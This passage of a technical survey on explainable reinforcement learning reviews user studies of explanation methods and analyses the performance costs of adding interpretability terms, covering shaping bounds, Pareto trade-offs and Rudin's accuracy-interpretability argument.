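The sentence also named the dangerous objects, a large advantage that has little to do with influence predictors. Participants needed only that fact for the next two rounds, and neither the heatmap nor the Q-values made it explicit. A hand-written sentence such as "the agent avoids blue squares" might have worked just as well.

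The predictors matched the agent fairly well but imperfectly. Choosing the action with the highest positive influence minus negative influence reproduced the agent's choice 72% of the time, and 83% where at least one influence was strong. For Crafter, a Minecraft-like game, the team later trained 15 predictors whose combined values came within about 3% of the agent's own. This comparison doesn't show whether people can follow an explanation with 15 possible influences.

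### Identifying the goal

A newer experiment had less encouraging results. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of one agent's decision at a time and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. One of the four explanation methods was temporal reward decomposition (TRD), which lists the rewards the agent expects at each future step. Participants saw this list as a chart covering 40 steps, with a written summary.

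| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| TRD chart and summary | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and most of TRD's advantage over guessing came from one goal. People identified the agent that was trying to die 50.5% of the time, because it was the only one with negative rewards. Their accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%. Steady small rewards could come from dots or from staying alive, and the chart doesn't show which.

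The result counts against this presentation of TRD, but the method might do better with other readers. Some participants said the survey or the explanations confused them, and each person answered only four questions per explanation. The agents also sometimes played badly, which makes any goal harder to recognise.

### Feeling informed

Ratings alone would have been misleading in several of these experiments. In Amitai and colleagues' first study, the group that saw plain clips gave the highest average satisfaction score, 5.4 out of 7, but had the lowest accuracy. The differences in satisfaction weren't significant, even though one group was right 31% of the time and another 64%. In the second study, 53% of participants ranked the combination of explanations last, although it helped them most. One participant called it too confusing.

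Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. In the goal experiment, people who saw a sentence describing the next action and felt very confident were right 21% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They also rated that explanation almost as easy to understand as the video (3.50 versus 3.56 out of 5), though the video made them nearly twice as accurate. Towers and colleagues found at most a weak link between accuracy and what people said about their own understanding.

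The influence-predictor study is an exception. Its participants found the sentences easier to understand than the heatmaps or Q-values, and 89% of those who called their explanation useful got both predictions right. Ratings and accuracy may agree when the explanation is one short sentence and participants are tested on its content.

Some recent work still relies on opinions as evidence that explanations help people. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) draw causal graphs for an already trained agent in a strategy game. They measured the graphs' fidelity quantitatively, but their evidence that the graphs help people comes from an exploratory study in which experts said the tool was useful.

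### Finding faults

Engineers use reward decomposition mainly to find faults, but researchers have rarely tested it for that. The best evidence from a controlled experiment with reward bars comes from the eight students who noticed the tank's aversion to hitting allies. But the researchers asked participants at every decision about any misbehaviour they had seen, which gave the students a reason to look for faults. The people who built the lander and the walking robot found those agents' faults because they knew what sensible values would look like.

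A more direct test found that explanations from *ACTER* (2024), a post-hoc method, did not help non-experts diagnose or correct failures. *ACTER* explains a failure by showing how different earlier actions would have prevented it. Participants saw car crashes on a simulated highway, along with these explanations, and had to work out what the car should have done. The result doesn't show that reward bars would also fail, but it does show that a reasonable explanation may not help people.

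### Robots that show their intentions

Legible motion can help people without requiring them to study a chart, and some recent results are based on people's behavior rather than their opinions. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot share control, and the robot moves in a way that reveals which goal it has inferred the person has, sometimes by first veering slightly off the direct path. Users rated this as more intuitive and put in 27% less effort, because they could see sooner that the robot had inferred their goal correctly and let it take over. The reduction was 47% in simulation, which is a reason for caution about the simulated observers that most legibility research relies on.

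The benefit also depends on the setting. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares robots that make their destination clear as they pass people in a hallway with robots that make clear which side they will pass on. According to the title, the effects vary with what the motion represents and with whether the person is distracted. Training a robot to be legible to an attentive observer may therefore help little when the people it passes are looking at their phones.

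### Small games and short sessions

The reward-bar studies tested students and online workers, who are reasonable stand-ins for the public but not for engineers. An engineer would know what a Q-value is and could spend days with one agent. The online studies of influence predictors and goal identification took about 10 and 14 minutes, so they mostly measure first impressions. Anderson and colleagues ran the longest sessions, at two hours, and warn that even 14 decisions may be too few for people to form an accurate picture of the agent.

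The agents were also simple, with two to six reward components, while MacGlashan and colleagues' lander had nine. The students with six bars and several saliency maps were already running out of time, so there is little reason to assume the benefits would carry over to an agent with twenty components. These experiments showed people every bar, but larger agents may need software that picks out the few that matter, as a minimal sufficient explanation does.

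Studies with people are rare. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included one. An experiment that gave engineers an unfamiliar agent with a planted fault, and gave half of them the reward bars, would settle more than another round of ratings. It would measure how many in each group found the fault and how long they took.

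## What do these losses cost in performance?

An agent that is easier to understand may be worse at its task. How much worse depends mainly on whether the extra loss trains a head that only observes the agent, trains a head that shares the agent's network, or changes the reward.

### Heads that only observe

An observing head, such as a belief map or an influence predictor, sends no gradient into the agent, so it costs no return.

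The head still takes time and memory, which matters when training time is fixed. If a head cuts the number of training steps per second by 10%, an agent that would have trained for 1 million steps overnight completes only 900,000. After training, an operator can switch the head off whenever nobody is reading its output.

### Heads that share the network

A shared head doesn't change what earns reward, so any drop in performance comes from learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (He and colleagues, 2022) provides the most evidence on this, though it studies losses meant to improve performance, not interpretability. Each loss takes some of the states, actions and rewards in a short sequence and trains the network to predict others. There are about 7.5 × 10²⁰ such losses, so the team used an evolutionary search. They trained agents with 100 candidate losses, kept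 the best quarter, altered those to make the next 100, and repeated.

The search covered three simulated robot tasks in which the agent sees images, and it used up to 16,000 GPU hours per task. Another search covered three tasks in which the agent receives positions and speeds as numbers. The team then compared the average scores of losses that included a familiar kind of prediction and losses that didn't. The maximum score is 1,000, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

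| Task | Input | Predicting the reward | Predicting the next state | Reconstructing the current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Images | −31* | +1 | +42* |
| Reacher | Images | +38* | +28* | +71* |
| Walker | Images | −8 | +22 | +14 |
| Cheetah | Numbers | −33* | +94* | −50* |
| Hopper | Numbers | −11* | +16* | −26* |
| Quadruped | Numbers | −114* | −28 | −82* |

Agents trained to predict rewards scored significantly lower in four of the six tasks and higher in one. Many interpretability methods also train a network to predict rewards, so they may lower performance too. UNREAL's gains from a shared reward predictor evidently don't carry over to every task.

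The figures are averages over many different losses, not controlled comparisons, and a loss that predicted the reward usually predicted other things too. Many candidates were altered copies of earlier ones, so the significance tests probably overstate the certainty. The team trained only one agent per candidate during the search. The loss that won the image search had two rewards among its targets, so predicting rewards can work well in the right combination. After 100,000 steps on the image version of Cheetah, agents with this loss scored 449, compared with 299 for CURL, a well-known hand-designed alternative. After 500,000 steps, the scores were 613 and 518.

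An engineer who suspects that a shared head is hurting the agent can block the head's gradient and train again. The head then learns from the shared layers without changing them. This doesn't work for component Q-values, because the agent needs them to choose its actions. SAC-D therefore had to manage the conflicts between its heads' gradients instead.

### A bound on the lost return

When the interpretability term is part of the reward, a short calculation gives an upper bound on how much return the best policy can lose. *IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) proves this bound for a method that penalises outcomes a designer doesn't want. The method isn't meant to make agents interpretable, but the proof works for any bounded penalty.

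Let J(π) be the task return of a policy and C(π) its total discounted cost, such as a measure of how unpredictable it is. Let π₀ be the policy with the highest return and π_λ the policy with the highest value of J − λC. By definition, π_λ does at least as well as π₀ on that combined objective:

$$J(\pi_\lambda) - \lambda C(\pi_\lambda) \ge J(\pi_0) - \lambda C(\pi_0)$$

Moving the terms around gives the bound:

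$$J(\pi_0) - J(\pi_\lambda) \le \lambda\,\big(C(\pi_0) - C(\pi_\lambda)\big)$$

The return an agent gives up is at most λ times the reduction in its interpretability loss. If λ is 0.5, an agent that lowers this loss from 60 to 20 gives up at most 20 points of return.

Before training, nobody knows how far the cost will fall. If each step costs between 0 and C_max, the total discounted cost can't exceed C_max/(1 − γ), so the performance loss is at most λC_max/(1 − γ). If λ = 0.5, C_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 50 points. Wu and colleagues note that the bound can be far above the actual loss, especially when γ is close to 1.

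Real training rarely finds the best policy. If the trained agent falls short of the best combined score by ε, it can lose up to ε more return than the bound allows. Engineers can tell that the training is at fault when an agent loses more return than λ times the reduction in cost, because the ordinary agent would then have scored higher even on the penalised objective. The Ant robot that mostly stopped walking under an entropy-rate penalty appears to be such a case.

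### A choice that flips at 0.72

Return can fall abruptly as λ rises, although the bound might suggest a gradual decline. Wu and colleagues show this with a single decision between two actions. The designer wants one outcome to occur 75% of the time and another to occur 25% of the time. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an action's outcome distribution and the preferred one.

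One action produces exactly the preferred odds, so it has no penalty, but it earns no reward. The other earns 1 point and always leads to the less preferred outcome, so its penalty is log(1/0.25) = log 4, or about 1.39. Its combined value is 1 − 1.39λ, which is negative when λ exceeds 1/log 4, or about 0.72.

The best agent still earns the full point at a penalty weight of 0.5 but earns nothing at 0.75. A designer who tried only 0.25 and 0.5 would see no drop in reward and might wrongly conclude that the penalty never reduces performance.

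In problems with many steps, the best policy is guaranteed to stay optimal if λC_max/(1 − γ) is smaller than the smallest gap in value between the best and second-best actions in any state. Suppose the smallest gap is the lander's 3-point advantage from firing its engine. With C_max at 1 and γ at 0.99, any λ below 0.03 is then safe. In practice, the smallest gap is usually unknown and may be tiny.

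If two actions are equally good, even a tiny penalty determines which one the agent chooses, but neither choice loses any return. For example, a robot that can pass an obstacle equally well on either side could always pass on the left, which would make it easier to predict without reducing its return.

A penalty can even improve results within a fixed training time. In a task that requires an agent to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, agents trained with Wu and colleagues' penalty at a weight of 0.01 succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 90.5% without it. The penalty grew with the distance to the goal, so it gave the agent extra guidance. The result comes from three training runs per setting, and the experiment doesn't show whether a plain penalty for distance would have worked as well.

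### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Potential-based shaping is the exception to the rule that a term in the reward can change the best policy. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, with matching discounts. If the potential is zero at the end, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state:

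$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy that starts in the same state therefore gets the same total bonus, so the bonus doesn't change how the policies rank. In a lecture, Klassen (2016) illustrates what goes wrong otherwise. A bicycle loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. Each round trip then earns 1 point, so without discounting, the bicycle can earn more by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. With potentials, a move back also takes away the 3 points, and a round trip loses 2. In a 1998 experiment, an agent that was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalised for riding away went in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

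In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions, potential-based bonuses and rescaling are the only reward changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. Because a potential-based bonus such as VRAIL's keeps the best policy the same, it can't make a perfectly trained agent more predictable. A designer who wants different behaviour has to use a term that could lower return.

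### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Adding a penalty with a weight can also skip policies that a designer would have liked. Take the jerky and steady landing styles from the earlier example, and add a third between them:

| Landing style | Return | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Jerky | 240 | 10 |
| Middle | 230 | 20 |
| Steady | 225 | 40 |

All three styles are *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other style is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A designer who wants the most predictable style with a return of at least 228 would choose the middle one. However, its total is higher than the jerky style's only if λ is above 1, and higher than the steady style's only if λ is below 0.25, so no value of λ gives it the highest total.

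*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with three policies, of which a weighted sum can find only two. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies can be random, but may miss some if policies must be deterministic.

An agent can improve its average scores by choosing between policies at random. A lander that chooses between the jerky and steady styles by coin flip before each flight averages 232.5 for return and 25 for predictability, which beats the middle style on both. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a mixture of deterministic policies can reproduce any Pareto-optimal policy, and it needs no more policies than there are objectives. Mixing is little help to an observer, who would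 not know which style to expect on the next flight, and the average predictability score of 25 does not include that uncertainty.

*Chebyshev scalarisation* avoids the problem by comparing each policy with an ideal point with the best value of every objective, here 240 and 40. It picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If a point of return counts twice as much as a point of predictability, the largest weighted shortfalls are 30 for jerky, 20 for middle and 30 for steady, so the method picks the middle style. Qiu and colleagues recommend this approach because it can find every Pareto-optimal policy.

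Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested linear and Chebyshev weighting with Q-learning on two small tasks. Both methods often lost good compromises that the agent had found during training, and it was hard to choose weights that covered the full range of compromises. They also note that Q-learning with the Chebyshev rule may not converge to a Pareto-optimal policy.

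### Measuring simplicity without people

To find out how much performance is lost by making policies simpler, researchers need to measure simplicity, but experiments with people are slow and expensive. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler and colleagues measure it by computer instead. They use the time a policy takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and the size of its code in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

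Both numbers depend on how the program is written. Software libraries can multiply whole tables of numbers in a single instruction, which hides work a person would have to do. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into plain Python, with every multiplication and comparison written out. A linear policy for MountainCar becomes three weighted sums of position and speed, followed by a search for the largest. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got nearly the same score regardless of their size.

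The two measures often give conflicting results. Trees look simpler than neural networks when judged by time, because the agent follows only one branch, but a compact network can look simpler than a tree when judged by size. These patterns fit earlier research on how people read models, but the team didn't test people. Neither measure accounts for whether the policy's inputs mean anything to a person.

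Simpler policies did not always perform worse. On Lunar Lander, simplifying the policy up to a point did not reduce return. In Pong, only policies below a certain level of complexity solved the game, perhaps because simple policies generalise better. The number of values in the state was by far the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

The study counted half-cheetah as solved at a return of 3,000, but the network in Ringer and Tokic's tests scored 8,898, so a policy could "solve" the task with about a third of that network's return. The study's Atari results may be too pessimistic, because it had only about 400 distilled policies to choose from, compared with about 35,000 for the classic control tasks.

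Return also doesn't fall smoothly as a policy shrinks. As Ringer and Tokic pruned their lander tree to 32 leaves, its average return fell to 138 points at 116 leaves, then recovered to 206. Part of this may be noise, but an engineer who stopped pruning at the first large drop would have missed the smaller and better tree.

### The reported costs side by side

The table collects the published changes in return for the main training-time methods.

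| Method | Where the term acts | Test environments | Reported change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief map | Observing table or network | Blackjack, cartpole, taxi | None, by design |
| Influence predictors | Observing networks | Grid, Crafter | None, by design |
| SAC-D | Shared critic | Eight control tasks | Slightly up with gradient correction, down without |
| Embedded self-prediction | Network that computes the Q-values | Cartpole, lander, Tug of War | No significant difference on cartpole and lander |
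| Temporal reward decomposition | Outputs that sum to the Q-value | Three Atari games | Up 3% to 13%, from one seed |
| Entropy-rate penalty (k = 0.5) | Reward | Three simulated robots | Down 14% to 61% |
| Legibility bonus (MAAL) | Leader's reward | Maze tasks | Success up 5 to 10 percentage points |
| Fee per question (CUSTARD) | Reward and available actions | Two small tasks | Close to distilled trees |
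| Prover-verifier game | Reward | School maths problems | About half the usual gain in accuracy |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because each method was compared with a different baseline. CUSTARD's results compare one tree with another, so they don't show how much performance a tree loses relative to a network. The retrained Atari agents had more training than their teachers. MacGlashan and colleagues ran SAC-D with settings that others had published for SAC, which may have favoured SAC.

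Return figures leave out the training needed for tuning. By default, the public code for *IncentRL* searches for a good weight by training 153 agents for 2 million steps each, or 306 million steps in total. A table that compares only the best agent with an ordinary one greatly understates how much training the penalty required. The studies also use anywhere from one to 50 seeds, and nearly all their tasks are small simulations. Qing and colleagues add that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating explanations, so the same loss of return doesn't bring a comparable gain in understanding in each case.

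### Must interpretability cost performance?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. Rudin argues that simple models often do as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features. For example, a model with three short rules predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that needs more than 130 inputs.

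Rudin also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy, because people who understand a model can fix its faults. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while understanding the results helped the team correct the data and significantly improve the predictions. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, MacGlashan and colleagues' walking robots learned sooner after the component values showed that the penalty for falling was too strong at the start.

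Most of Rudin's evidence comes from predictions about separate cases, where one mistake doesn't affect the next case. An agent's mistake changes the states it faces next, so small errors can build up. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, extend the argument to sequences of actions. They prove that any maze with rectangular obstacles has an optimal policy that is a shallow decision tree. In two dimensions, the edges of the obstacles divide the maze into a grid. The agent finds its cell in the grid by binary search, goes to the best nearby corner, then moves from corner to corner until it reaches the goal.

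The tree's depth grows only logarithmically with the number of obstacles. With 100 obstacles, the tree uses about 16 questions to locate the agent and a few more to choose a corner. But the grid can have about 40,000 cells, so nobody could read the whole tree. Kohler and colleagues object that a policy isn't interpretable just because it is a tree.

The experiments on harder tasks are less favourable to Rudin's view. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* reports that its distilled trees performed as well as the original networks. But Ringer and Tokic's trees did far worse than the networks on two simulated robots, even though the robots' states consist of meaningful features, such as joint angles. Larger trees might have closed the gap, but they would have been even harder to read. Mansour and colleagues say that it is unknown how much performance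 is lost to interpretability in games such as Go, because a good interpretable policy may exist that nobody has found.

Restricting the form of a policy can never raise the best possible return, because it only removes options. It can still help in practice if training would otherwise settle on a worse policy. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) shows that every relationship between accuracy and interpretability can arise, and that a restriction can make a good model harder to compute. This is consistent with results for decision trees, where reinforcement learning often missed the best small tree even on a two-by-two grid.

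Rudin's argument is about the form of a model, so it doesn't settle how performance changes when a designer rewards an agent for behaving differently. Better algorithms may one day find a readable policy that lands as well as the best network. But if overtaking saves time and makes a car harder to predict, a car that never overtakes in order to stay predictable will arrive later, however well it was trained.
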